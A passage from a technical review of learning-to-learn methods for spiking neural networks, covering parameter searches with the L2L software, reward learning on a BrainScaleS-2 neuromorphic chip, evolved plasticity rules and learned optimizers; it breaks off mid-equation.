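Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics*, took feature-based fitness much further. They wanted to simulate the large pyramidal cells of the cortex with little computation. These cells receive sensory signals near the cell body and contextual signals from other brain areas at a distant tuft of branches. If both kinds arrive together, the cell fires a rapid burst of spikes. The usual simplified neuron has a single compartment and can't distinguish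 the two inputs, so the new model has one compartment for the cell body and another for the distant branches. It has more than 30 parameters to fit.

The fitness is the sum of many scores. Four are based on a 1999 laboratory experiment in which Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann injected short pulses of current into the cell body, the branches or both. These scores reward the right number of spikes in each case. Others use steady two-second currents to reward a strong, roughly linear increase in firing once the burst mechanism switches on, and to penalise excessively high firing rates. Another group compares the model with a standard one-compartment neuron, which it should resemble when current enters only the cell body.

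Pastorelli and colleagues ran L2L's genetic algorithm with 100 individuals for 100 generations, and repeated the search 30 times from new random populations. That comes to about 300,000 evaluations. Most of the repeats found suitable neurons. The one they selected responds to short pulses as follows:

| Current pulse | Response at the cell body |
|---|---|
| Branches only, peak 1,345 picoamperes | Voltage rises by 15 millivolts, no spike |
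| Cell body only, 1,150 picoamperes for 5 milliseconds | One spike |
| Both of these, the branches 5 milliseconds later | Burst of three spikes |
| Branches only, peak 1,830 picoamperes | Burst |

The fitness rewarded exactly these responses, so the table is mainly evidence that the search worked. Pastorelli and colleagues ran a better test of the model by putting the same parameters, without refitting them, into a larger model with 14 more sites on the cell's branches. In the first three situations, the larger model again gave no spike, one spike and a burst of three. The extra compartment added only about 4 per cent to the running time of a network of 12,500 neurons, after an adjustment for differences in activity.

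This search had an easier target than the Arbor fit, since it aimed at a pattern of behaviour rather than a particular recording. The difference in fitness still seems important, because none of the pulse scores compares voltages moment by moment and a slightly late spike is therefore not penalized.

Pastorelli and colleagues also suggest that natural evolution could readily have found the burst mechanism, because their search needed only a hundred generations of a hundred individuals. This conclusion seems too strong, because they wrote the scores by hand to guide the search towards the burst and drew the first generation from biologically plausible ranges.

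### Ants and the price of a collision

The ant colony runs in NetLogo, the agent simulator from the previous section. Fifteen ants search for food and carry it back to a nest, and they can drop pheromone, a scent that other ants can follow. A copy of the same small spiking network controls each ant. Twelve input neurons respond to inputs such as the smell of pheromone, the direction of the nest and the sight of food, and four output neurons move the ant and release pheromone. The outer loop sets 250 connection weights, each between −20 and 20, and 250 delays, which determine how long a spike takes to cross each connection.

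The fitness adds up rewards and costs over every ant $j$ and every time step $t$:

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\left(N_j^{(t)} + F_j^{(t)} - C_j^{(t)}\right).$$

$N$ is the reward for returning to the nest with food, $F$ is the reward for touching food, and $C$ is the cost of the ant's actions.

| Event | Effect on fitness |
|---|---|
| Returning to the nest with food | +220 |
| Touching food | +1.5 |
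| Turning | −0.02 |
| Dropping pheromone | −0.05 |
| Moving | −0.25 |
| Resting | −0.5 |

The reward for one delivery offsets the penalty for 880 moves. Yegenoglu and colleagues explain that with a smaller reward for returning, the ants kept exploring long after they had found food, which slowed the search. The researchers penalized resting twice as heavily as moving so that the ants would explore at all.

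In the first generations the ants wandered and brought nothing back, and even the best colony had a negative fitness. After around 200 generations the average was consistently positive and the best colony scored nearly 10,000. By generation 800 the best score was close to 15,000, which requires at least about 67 deliveries. The average had levelled off at around 5,000. Each generation of 98 colonies took less than two minutes.

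NetLogo comes with an ant model that follows fixed, hand-written rules, such as turning round after finding food. It finishes the foraging task in about 15,000 steps, while the evolved network takes between 15,000 and 20,000. The gap narrows when the pheromone evaporates faster and spreads less. The search did not beat the hand-written rules, at least under ordinary conditions, but it came fairly close without being given any rules for handling food.

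Yegenoglu and colleagues then added a penalty to discourage collisions between ants. The search became much harder, and the ants began to spin on the spot or stop moving after a few steps. The table suggests why. Turning lowers fitness by 0.02, less than any other action, so spinning presumably avoids collisions with the least loss of fitness. A delivery would raise fitness far more, but a colony in an early generation hasn't discovered deliveries. It can only improve its fitness by reducing its penalties, and the new rule increased the penalties from moving around.

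More generations might have solved the problem, but Yegenoglu and colleagues think it more likely that the fitness would need to change. Even in the version without collisions, balancing the fitness took several trials and manual adjustments. In effect, a person was running a third loop around the other two, setting rewards and seeing what the search produced. The 800 generations don't include this work.

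### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on the hill. Its motor is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must swing back and forth to build up speed. At each step a controller can accelerate the car left or right, or do nothing. The task counts as solved if the car reaches the flag in an average of 110 steps or fewer over 100 consecutive attempts.

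The controller here is a spiking network with 60 input neurons, five middle neurons and three output neurons. Thirty of the inputs each stand for a range of positions, and the other thirty for a range of velocities. The network runs for 20 milliseconds of simulated time per step, and the output neuron that spikes most determines the action. Each middle neuron receives all 60 inputs and connects to all three outputs, which gives 60 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 315 weights.

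The fitness is the furthest position $p$ that the car reaches in 110 steps:

$$f = \max_{t \le 110}\; p(t).$$

The flag is at position 0.5. Using position as the fitness lets the search rank networks that don't reach the flag by how far up the hill they got. A score of 1 for reaching the flag and 0 otherwise would probably have given nearly all the early networks the same fitness. The best fitness turned positive after 50 generations and reached 0.5 at around generation 160, and the average settled at about 0.3.

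Each attempt starts from a random position and velocity, so a network can get a high score because it had an easy start. Yegenoglu and colleagues therefore tested the fittest network on 1,000 more attempts. It took 101 steps on average, which is few enough to solve the task. Every network that reaches the flag within 110 steps gets the same fitness of 0.5, so arriving even earlier doesn't increase it. This may be why the final average is only a little below the threshold.

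### The ensemble Kalman filter

The largest of the five searches uses the ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen developed to estimate the state of a changing system, such as the weather, from noisy measurements. *The Ensemble Kalman Filter for Inverse Problems* (2012) adapted the filter to find unknown parameters from known outputs, and L2L uses this version.

The filter starts with a group of candidate settings, called the ensemble. Write $u_j$ for the parameters of individual $j$, $G(u_j)$ for the outputs the program produces with them, and $y$ for the outputs it should produce. One update has three steps:

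1. Run every individual and record its outputs.
2. Measure, across the ensemble, how the parameters vary together with the outputs ($C_{uG}$) and how the outputs vary among themselves ($C_{GG}$).
3. Move each individual in proportion to its own error, using these two quantities to turn an error in the outputs into a change in the parameters.

In its standard form, the update is

$$u_j \;\leftarrow\; u_j + C_{uG}\,(C_{GG} + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\bigl(y - G(u_j)\bigr),$$

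where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a number the user picks. A small $\gamma$ gives large steps, which may overshoot, and a large one gives cautious steps.

For example, if a program with one parameter $u$ outputs $2u$ and the output should be 10, the answer is $u = 5$. The filter isn't given the formula or its derivative. It starts with three individuals at 1, 2 and 3, which give outputs of 2, 4 and 6. Then $C_{uG} = 4/3$ and $C_{GG} = 8/3$, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ each individual moves by about 0.42 times the error in its output. After one update, the individuals are at 4.37, 4.53 and 4.68, all near the answer.

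Kovachki and Stuart (2018), in *Ensemble Kalman Inversion*, explain this as approximate gradient descent in which differences between ensemble members replace derivatives. They trained several kinds of neural network with variants of the method and found these variants competitive with the usual gradient-based training.

The example also shows a weakness of the update, which draws the individuals together. They began two units apart and are now only 0.3 apart, so their differences carry much less information, and a second update moves their average only from 4.53 to 4.58. *Accuracy Boost in Ensemble Kalman Inversion via Ensemble Control Strategies* (2025) calls this tendency ensemble collapse.

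A more fundamental limit is that each update only adds up multiples of existing individuals. If every individual started with the same value for some weight, that weight would never change. In general, the search stays within the *span* of the first generation, meaning all the settings that one can make by scaling and adding its members. *Sampling error correction in ensemble Kalman inversion* (2021) concludes that when there are fewer individuals than unknowns, one has to choose a first generation whose span contains the solution. In a numerical example from *Ensemble Kalman Inversion as an Inertial Interacting Particle System* (2026), the initial ensemble consisted of combinations of six sine waves. The standard method remained confined to those combinations and couldn't fit the data to the required accuracy.

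### Reading three digits

In the digit task, there are almost 300 times as many unknowns as individuals. The optimizee is a *reservoir network*, in which a large pool of randomly connected neurons turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity. The search adjusts only the connections from the pool to the output neurons. The inputs are images of handwritten zeros, ones and twos from MNIST, a standard collection. Brighter pixels make the input neurons fire faster. The pool has 2,000 neurons, and each of the three digits has its own group of 12 output neurons. Each output neuron receives 800 connections from the pool, which gives 800 × 12 × 3 = 28,800 weights.

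In each generation the network sees ten images, for half a second each, and the group with the highest firing rate gives its answer. The fitness is

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2,$$

where the label $y$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and $\hat y$ is the network's output in the same form. The Kalman update itself works from the outputs and labels. The fitness serves to rank the individuals for an addition by Yegenoglu and colleagues, which replaces the worst tenth of each generation with copies of the best tenth plus random noise.

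The added noise helps against both weaknesses of the filter by keeping the ensemble from collapsing and letting the search leave the span of the first generation. The 98 initial individuals span at most 98 directions in a space of 28,800 dimensions. If the noise adds about ten new directions per generation, 320 generations bring the total to around 3,300, still less than an eighth of the space. This needn't matter much in practice, because many different sets of weights can probably separate three digits and the search only has to reach one. *Sampling error correction in ensemble Kalman inversion* notes that the restriction can even help by keeping the solution simple, much as a penalty on large coefficients does in regression.

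The best fitness passed 0.9 by generation 50, rose to nearly 1, and later fell back to about 0.9. The average fitness rose steadily. Each generation took less than three minutes, so the whole search would have taken at most 16 hours.

A fitness of 0.9 isn't the same as 90 per cent accuracy. If the network's answer counts as 1 for the digit it picks and 0 for the other two, and the mean covers all three digits, even a wrong answer scores one third. Random guessing would then average 0.56, and a fitness of 0.9 would mean 85 per cent accuracy.

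The curve for the best individual also makes the method look better than it is. Yegenoglu and colleagues tested the networks every tenth generation on images from outside the training set, but only ten at a time. If 98 networks all guessed at random on ten images, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them got seven or more right. The ten images in a batch also show the same digit. If this is true of the test batches too, a network that always gives one answer would get a perfect score whenever that digit came up. The steady rise in the average is better evidence that the networks improved.

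### A whole brain with two parameters

The Virtual Brain simulates each brain region as a single unit, with equations for its average activity. Doctors and researchers would like to adjust such models to individual patients. Here the model has 76 regions with a standard wiring diagram, and the outer loop sets only two constants: how strongly the regions influence each other and how fast signals travel between them.

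The fitness is a correlation of correlations. The optimizee first computes how closely the activity of each pair of regions rises and falls together, using the ordinary correlation coefficient

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{\text{Cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\sigma_y}.$$

This gives a 76-by-76 table, the *functional connectivity*. The optimizee then correlates its entries with the physical connection strengths in the wiring diagram. A high score means that strongly wired regions are also active together, and the expectation that they should be is based on earlier brain research. The score uses no recordings of brain activity, so this tests the method and doesn't yet fit the simulation to a patient.

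A graphics processor runs 1,024 simulations at once, each with its own pair of constants. Yegenoglu and colleagues adapted L2L's gradient ascent to receive all 1,024 fitness values together, pick the best and set a new range of constants for the next generation. With four individuals, each launching a batch of 1,024, the search reached its best fitness after 30 generations. They estimate that a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could run about 62,000 simulations per generation in roughly the same time.

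They also say that a search with one simulation per generation would need at least 30,720 generations to find the same result, because 30 × 1,024 = 30,720. This doesn't follow, because a search that runs one simulation at a time can use every result to decide where to look next, whereas the 1,024 simulations in a batch all start before any has finished. The large batch saves waiting time but may well use more simulations in total.

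### Grid search as a baseline

Yegenoglu and colleagues compare L2L's searches with grid search for the digits and the ants. They calculate that a grid with 20 values for each parameter would need $20^{28{,}000}$ runs for the digits (the exponent should presumably be 28,800) and $20^{500}$, a 651-digit number, for the ants.

These figures show how large the spaces are, but they are little evidence of how good the search is. Any method that doesn't try every combination passes this comparison, even random sampling. A fair baseline would use the same number of simulations. The ant search ran 78,400, so its result could be compared with the best forager among 78,400 random ant networks. For the digits, the obvious comparison is with regression, the usual way to train the output layer of a reservoir network, though it might need some adapting to spiking outputs. Yegenoglu and colleagues mention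 other reservoir networks that reached over 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, but say that differences in design and measurement make a direct comparison difficult.

The brain model is the only case where a grid would be a serious alternative. It has two parameters, so 30,720 runs are enough for a 175 by 175 grid, and the search used four times as many runs to reach its best fitness. A grid would also have mapped the fitness completely, which a researcher might value more than a single best point.

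### Where the learning happens

In all five cases the outer loop sets the simulation's parameters directly, and no learning rule changes them during a run. The digit network, for example, has the same weights after the tenth image as before the first. The ants come closest to an exception, since the pheromone on the ground changes what they do later in the run, but the network that responds to it stays the same. By the earlier distinctions, all five are therefore parameter searches. The digit network and the Mountain Car controller get better at their tasks from one generation to the next, but all of that learning happens in the outer loop, which takes the place of ordinary training.

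The change in the article's title reflects this to some extent. The preprint by Klijn and colleagues has "Hyper-Parameter Spaces" in its title, which became "Parameter and Hyper-Parameter Spaces" in the journal version. Yegenoglu and colleagues also propose moving the training of the digit network into the inner loop, so that the inner loop would contain a learner and the outer loop would tune the training method.

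In a sixth case, which the journal version leaves to its supplementary material, the inner loop itself adapts. Klijn and colleagues simulate a network that starts with no connections and grows its own. Each neuron has a target firing rate. It forms new connections when it is below the target and removes some when it is above. The outer loop sets the *growth rates*, which control how quickly connections change for excitatory neurons (which make other neurons more active) and inhibitory neurons (which make them less active). A badly chosen growth curve can make the network's activity swing wildly or never settle.

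For a simple network with 80 per cent excitatory neurons, the fitness is

$$f = \frac{1}{0.8\,d_e + 0.2\,d_i},$$

where $d_e$ is how far the excitatory neurons' average firing rate ends up above their target, and $d_i$ is the same difference for the inhibitory neurons. A run that takes more than 20 minutes gets a fitness of zero. As printed, the formula has a flaw. If the excitatory neurons fire one spike per second too fast and the inhibitory ones four too slowly, the two errors cancel and the fitness is infinite. The software presumably uses the absolute size of each error.

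Klijn and colleagues compared three search methods on this network. Simulated annealing spread its trials evenly over the whole range of growth rates, cross-entropy quickly concentrated on the best region, and gradient descent fell in between. They then used gradient descent on a larger model of a patch of cortex, with eight populations of neurons. After 25 generations, the best growth rates were 0.0030 new connection points per millisecond for excitatory neurons and 0.0029 for inhibitory ones.

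Here a rule inside the optimizee changes the network, and the outer loop tunes the rule. This is hyper-parameter tuning, which is closer to learning to learn than the five main cases are. It still isn't learning to learn in the strict sense, because each network had its own search and its own fixed targets. Klijn and colleagues don't report testing whether growth rates found on one network also work on another.

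## A neuromorphic chip that learns reward tasks

Unlike the growth-rate searches, which tuned one network at a time, Bohnstingl and colleagues tuned a learner across a family of tasks and tested it on unseen tasks. Their experiments therefore count as learning to learn in the strict sense. The optimizee was a small spiking network that learned from rewards alone. It ran on a *neuromorphic* chip, whose circuits imitate nerve cells. The outer loop ran the L2L software on an ordinary Linux computer. It set the constants of a standard learning rule in the first experiments and the rule itself in a later one.

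### The chip

The chip is a scaled-down prototype of BrainScaleS-2, a neuromorphic system from Heidelberg. It has 32 neurons and a grid of 32 × 32 synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons. Each synapse stores its weight in 6 bits, which allows only 64 values.

The neurons and synapses are analog circuits. Their currents and voltages change as those of the modelled cell would, but 1,000 times faster, so a process that takes a second in the brain takes a millisecond on the chip. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* explains that nothing in these circuits solves the equations of a nerve cell.

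A small digital processor on the same chip updates the weights. It also simulates the task, because an outside computer would run the task too slowly to keep up with the neurons. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, used a BrainScaleS-2 prototype in the same way to train a network on a simplified version of the video game Pong.

### Bandits and decision processes

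A *two-armed bandit* is a choice between two slot machines, called arms. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0. The agent doesn't know the probabilities and tries to earn as much as it can in 100 pulls. Bohnstingl and colleagues used two families of bandits. In *unstructured* bandits, the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In *structured* bandits, $p_1$ is random and $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, so the worse one arm is, the better the other is.

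This link makes each pull more informative. Suppose an agent pulls one arm, stays with it after a win and switches after a loss. On structured bandits, its second pull wins with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_1^2 + (1-p_1)^2\right] = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

On structured bandits, random choice wins half the time and always pulling the better arm wins three quarters of the time. Choosing an arm based on the result of a single pull achieves two thirds of the possible improvement over random choice. On unstructured bandits, the same strategy achieves only half of the possible improvement. A learner for structured bandits should therefore commit to an arm sooner.

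A *Markov decision process* adds states. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. An action with a poor reward may still be worth taking if it leads to a better state. The main family had two states and four actions, with all rewards and transition probabilities drawn at random for every new task. The fitness is the discounted total reward over 2,000 steps,

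$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r(t),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward at step $t$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Bohnstingl and colleagues rescale the scores they report so that random choice gets 0 and the best possible play gets 1. They find the best play for decision processes with value iteration, which computes it from a full description of the task. For bandits, they use an oracle that always pulls the better arm.

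### The learner in the inner loop

The network has one neuron for each state and one for each action. A choice takes three steps:

1. The neuron for the current state starts to fire, and a strong connection to itself keeps it firing.
2. Its spikes reach every action neuron through synapses with different weights. Larger weights make an action neuron spike sooner.
3. The first action neuron to spike determines the action. It also inhibits the other action neurons and silences the state neuron.

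If no action neuron spikes in time, the environment program picks an action at random. If several spike before the inhibition takes effect, it picks one of them at random. Weak inhibition therefore makes the agent explore more.

The weight $w_{ij}$ stands for the total future reward that the agent expects from taking action $i$ in state $j$. *Temporal-difference learning* improves this estimate by comparing it with a slightly later one, which takes account of the reward just received. The difference is

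$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma \max_k w_{kj'}(t) - w_{ij}(t),$$

where $j'$ is the state the agent has moved to. (The printed formula has the old state $j$ in the middle term, but the standard method uses the new one.)

A reward may owe something to earlier actions too. Each synapse therefore has an *eligibility trace* $e_{ij}$, a fading record of how recently the agent used it. At every step all traces shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$, and the trace of the synapse just used then goes up by 1. Every weight changes in proportion to its trace:

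$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \alpha\,\delta(t)\,e_{ij}(t).$$

For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and the agent uses three different synapses in a row, with $\delta = 1$ at the last step. The weight of the third synapse rises by 0.1, the second by 0.045 and the first by 0.020.

Each weight can take only 64 values, so weights can pile up at the top or bottom of their range, where they no longer distinguish good actions from bad. The processor therefore occasionally stretches them to fill a chosen range. For example, if the range is 0 to 60, weights of 10, 20 and 30 become 0, 30 and 60. This preserves the order of the weights, which determines the preferred action.

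The outer loop sets eight hyper-parameters:

| Hyper-parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Learning rate |
| $\gamma$ | Importance of future rewards in the update |
| $\lambda$ | How far back credit for a reward reaches |
| $\xi$ | Inhibition between action neurons |
| $\zeta$ | Inhibition of state neurons by action neurons |
| $f_{\text{rescale}}$ | How often the weights are stretched |
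| $W_{\text{max}}$ | Top of the range after stretching |
| $W_{\text{min}}$ | Bottom of the range after stretching |

Only $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ would appear in an ordinary software version of the rule. The other five come from the spiking network and its coarse weights, and good values for them would be hard to guess from theory.

The search averaged each candidate's fitness over 20 decision processes. On 50 test tasks, the tuned agent earned more reward than an agent with randomly chosen hyper-parameters, and learned faster in the first 200 steps. Tuning also helped on bandits, especially structured ones, although the untuned agent already learned them reasonably well. However, random settings are a weak baseline, and a comparison with settings an expert chose by hand would have been a better test of whether the outer loop is worth the computation it requires.

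### Four ways to search

Bohnstingl and colleagues tried four outer-loop optimizers on the decision processes.

*Cross-entropy search* fits a distribution to the best individuals in each generation and draws the next generation from it. Here the distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, over all the hyper-parameters at once. If the best three learning rates in a generation are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the next generation's learning rates centre on 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The Gaussian also captures which hyper-parameters tend to rise and fall together among the best individuals.

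*Evolution strategies* keep one central setting $\Theta$ and try many random changes $\epsilon_i$ to it. They rank the results and move the centre by a weighted sum of the changes,

$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta + \eta\sum_i u_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $u_i$ is larger for changes with a higher rank.

In *simulated annealing*, the search makes one random change at a time and always accepts an improvement. It sometimes accepts a worse setting $\Theta'$ as well, with probability

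$$\exp\left(\frac{f(\Theta') - f(\Theta)}{T}\right).$$

The temperature $T$ falls during the search. The search accepts a 0.1 drop in fitness 37 per cent of the time at $T = 0.1$ and almost never at $T = 0.01$. Accepting such drops early on lets the search escape from a mediocre peak. Bohnstingl and colleagues ran several such searches in parallel from different starting points.

*Numerical gradient ascent* estimates the slope of the fitness from random changes to a central setting and steps uphill.

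Cross-entropy and evolution strategies worked best. Parallel simulated annealing came close to them, and numerical gradient ascent didn't give good results at all.

### Why noise matters

The same hyper-parameters can score quite differently on two runs. The noise comes from the draw of tasks, random rewards, random choices of action and the hardware itself. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) lists constraints of chips that mix analog and digital parts, including noise, coarse number formats and mismatch, which means differences between circuits that should be identical.

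Noise is a particular problem for a search that relies on single scores. If 100 candidates all have a true fitness of 0.7, measured with a standard error of 0.1, the best of them will typically score about 0.95 purely by luck. If simulated annealing accepts that candidate and keeps its score, settings that are actually better will look worse, and the search may reject them. In cross-entropy search, a lucky candidate is only one of several that determine the next Gaussian. Averaging over more tasks reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many tasks.

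Noise affects slope estimates even more. Suppose the search compares two settings 0.01 apart, where the true slope is 1. Their true fitness differs by 0.01, but the noise in the measured difference is about 0.14, fourteen times as large.

Bohnstingl and colleagues attribute the methods' ranking to what each one searches for. Cross-entropy and evolution strategies search for a region where average fitness is high, while simulated annealing searches for a single good point. If the circuits behave slightly differently next time, a point in the middle of a good region still works, but a point on a narrow peak may not.

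This seems right for cross-entropy, but it doesn't fully explain why numerical gradient ascent failed. Evolution strategies are similar to gradient ascent, since they also make random changes and move toward higher scores. Ranking the scores limits the effect of one extreme score, but the size of the changes and the number of runs per step probably matter as much. The comparison also covers only eight hyper-parameters and one size of decision process, so it is weak evidence for ranking the methods in general.

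### Evolving the learning rule

For the next experiment, the outer loop designed the learning rule. *Plasticity* is the neuroscientists' word for changes in synapses, and Bohnstingl and colleagues call the tuning of its rules *meta-plasticity*. They replaced the temporal-difference formula with a small artificial neural network that computes the change in each weight:

$$w_{i}(t+1) = w_{i}(t) + f_{\text{ANN}}(\text{inputs};\theta).$$

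It has five inputs, seven hidden units and one output. The inputs are the time step, a flag that shows whether this synapse's arm was pulled, the reward, the synapse's own weight and the weight for the other arm. $\theta$ has 50 parameters if each unit has the usual constant term. The outer loop set $\theta$ and the two inhibition strengths by cross-entropy search on structured bandits. After the search, $\theta$ stayed fixed and the rule trained a spiking network on each new bandit.

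The evolved rule did much better than the tuned temporal-difference rule and matched the *Gittins index policy*, a classic strategy for bandits. The policy scores each arm by its record so far and the value of learning more about it, then pulls the arm with the higher score.

Matching this policy is impressive for two synapses and a fixed update rule, but a strategy that used the dependence between arms could beat it on structured bandits. Bohnstingl and colleagues computed the index as if the arms were independent, so the policy doesn't account for how a loss on one arm raises the estimated chance of reward on the other.

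The temporal-difference rule also seems to have had a handicap. For bandits, Bohnstingl and colleagues dropped the traces and set $\gamma = 1$. (They call this version TD(1), although it corresponds to $\lambda = 0$ in the trace formula.) A bandit has only one state, so the error becomes

$$\delta = r + \max_k w_k - w_i.$$

Neither the reward $r$ nor the gap between the largest weight and $w_i$ is ever negative, so the rule as written can never lower a weight. If the favoured arm gives no reward, the weights stay the same, although on a structured bandit a loss is as informative as a win. Setting $\gamma = 0$ would have made each weight follow its arm's average reward. Part of the evolved rule's advantage may therefore come from the choice of $\gamma$, which the outer loop couldn't change here.

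Bohnstingl and colleagues measured how much each input to the evolved rule contributes to the variation in its output. The flag and the reward contribute most. When an arm has just been pulled, its weight moves in the direction of the reward, much as in ordinary reward learning. The other arm's weight falls whatever the reward. Bohnstingl and colleagues suggest that the exact change in this weight doesn't matter as long as it doesn't rise and disturb the current belief about which arm is better.

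They also say that the evolved rule can counteract imperfections in the chip. This is plausible, since the search scored every candidate on the real hardware. But the experiment doesn't separate this effect from a better fit to the task. Running the same rule on an ideal simulated network, or on a second chip, would help tell them apart.

### Tuning on one family, testing on another

If hyper-parameters can store what a family of tasks has in common, settings tuned on one family should do better on that family than settings tuned on another. Bohnstingl and colleagues tested this by tuning both learning rules, once on structured bandits and once on unstructured bandits, and then testing all four tuned versions on structured bandits.

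Both rules performed better when tuned on structured bandits. The network started each test with no information about which arm was better, so the advantage must come from the hyper-parameters. Even the temporal-difference rule, with only four hyper-parameters for bandits, can store something useful about the family. Its initial learning rate and how fast that rate decays affect how soon the agent commits to an arm, and committing early helps on structured bandits.

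Bohnstingl and colleagues call this a test of transfer learning and conjecture that the evolved rule is better suited to transfer because it has more adjustable numbers. The test measures specialisation more directly than transfer. A large gap between the two ways of tuning means that a rule has adapted closely to its family, which could make it worse elsewhere. They didn't take the settings tuned on structured bandits and test them on unstructured ones, which would reveal any such loss of performance. The two families are also similar, with the same rewards and the same numbers of arms and pulls.

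### Speed

An outer loop needs thousands of inner runs, so a fast chip is useful. Bohnstingl and colleagues compared their chip with one core of a desktop processor running the same network in NEST, a standard simulator of spiking networks. They used decision processes with either two states and four actions or six states and eight actions.

The chip was faster than software on both tasks, even including communication time. The larger task took longer than the smaller one in software, but not on the chip. The same pattern held for complete outer-loop searches.

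The running time stays constant only while the network fits on the chip. The larger task needs 14 of the 32 neurons, and a task with 20 states and 20 actions would need more than 32. The factor of 1,000 compares the chip with biology, not with software. The software version could probably have been faster, since its learning rule and tasks ran in Python on a single core. One could spread the candidates over many cores, though one could also add more chips.

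*The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes a way to connect several of the chips, which should ease the limit on network size. Software from Heidelberg University now lets users define plasticity rules for the embedded processors within an ordinary network description.

### Does the outer loop need the chip?

Bohnstingl and colleagues scored every candidate on the chip itself. In *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn*, Ortner, Petschenig and colleagues (2025) instead ran the outer loop entirely in software, with gradients, and then moved the result to their chip. The chip stores weights in a material that electrical pulses switch between an ordered and a disordered state.

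In Ortner and colleagues' first test, the outer loop set the starting weights of an image-recognition network so that it could learn new handwritten characters quickly. On the chip, the network received five examples of each of five new characters and updated its last layer four times. Each update changed only 1,120 of 342,720 memory devices. On 100 new tasks, the chip was as accurate as the software version. Simulating the chip's low precision during meta-training made no difference. The outer loop took 30,000 iterations, which they considered infeasible on the chip.

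In their second test, a spiking network had to steer a robot arm along a new path after a single update. Over four paths, the average error was 2.2 centimetres in software, 6.7 on the chip and 7.8 with the real arm. The chip's error was about three times that of the software, although Ortner and colleagues describe its performance as on a par with software. Tuning in software seems to be enough when the task tolerates imprecise weights, as sorting images into five classes does. For continuous movement, it might still be worth including the real chip in the outer loop.

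Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FireFly-P*, also tune in software, but they evolve a plasticity rule, as Bohnstingl and colleagues did. Their rule changes the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = a_{ij}S_jS_i + b_{ij}S_j + c_{ij}S_i + d_{ij},$$

where $S_j$ and $S_i$ are fading records of each neuron's recent spikes. An evolution strategy sets the coefficients. They then stay fixed while the weights start at zero and change continually as the robot moves. In one task, the search trained a simulated walking robot on eight directions, and Li and colleagues tested it on 72 new ones. Networks with this rule adapted faster and performed better than networks whose weights the researchers had trained directly.

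The rule runs on a small reprogrammable digital chip, which computes an action and updates the weights in 8 microseconds. The design software estimates that the chip uses 0.713 watts. Li and colleagues stress that the search produces a general learning rule, not a finely tuned set of weights. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because every synapse has its own four coefficients, and the constant term $d_{ij}$ alone could push each weight towards a value set during the search. The seven-unit rule on the Heidelberg chip could not hold a separate target for each weight, because both synapses shared the rule.

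### How flexible should a rule be?

*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) keeps the form of the learning rule fixed and uses the outer loop to learn when to apply it. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the two neurons it connects, multiplied by a signal that all synapses share. A small control network computes this signal from feedback on the last answer and from the main network's activity. The neurons don't spike, so the outer loop can train both networks by gradient descent.

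Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, give reasons to be careful with flexible rules in spiking networks. They searched for rules in large simulated networks with a method that, like cross-entropy search, maintains a Gaussian over the parameters. A simple six-parameter rule for the connections from inhibitory to excitatory neurons kept the network firing at a target of 10 spikes per second, even in runs longer than those used for training. A richer rule also scored well during the search, but in longer runs the network's activity swung widely around the target.

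The search became less reliable when two rules acted at once. Some pairs of rules achieved the goal of a stronger response to a familiar stimulus than to a new one, but produced activity unlike that of a real brain. Confavreux and colleagues found it hard to write a score that excluded such solutions in advance. They also found that many different rules could do the same job equally well. The evolved bandit rule, which always weakens the arm that the agent didn't pull, may be one of many that work, and another search might well have found a different one.

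## A recurrent network trained to train other networks

The evolved rule on the Heidelberg chip had about 50 adjustable numbers, few enough for a search that uses only scores. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the outer gradient to train an update rule with roughly 5,000. Their 2016 paper did much to establish the word "optimizee" and is still a starting point for later work on learned optimizers.

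### The update and the outer loss

As described earlier, a learned optimizer adds an update $g_t$ to the parameters $\theta$ at every inner step in order to reduce $f(\theta)$, such as the loss of a small neural network:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t, \qquad (g_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m(\nabla f(\theta_t),\, h_t,\, \phi).$$

Here $m$ is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with weights $\phi$. An LSTM is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory $h_t$ from one step to the next, so each update can depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Many hand-designed optimizers get a similar effect from *momentum*, a running average of recent gradients.

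The outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\,w_1 f(\theta_1) + w_2 f(\theta_2) + \dots + w_T f(\theta_T)\,\bigr],$$

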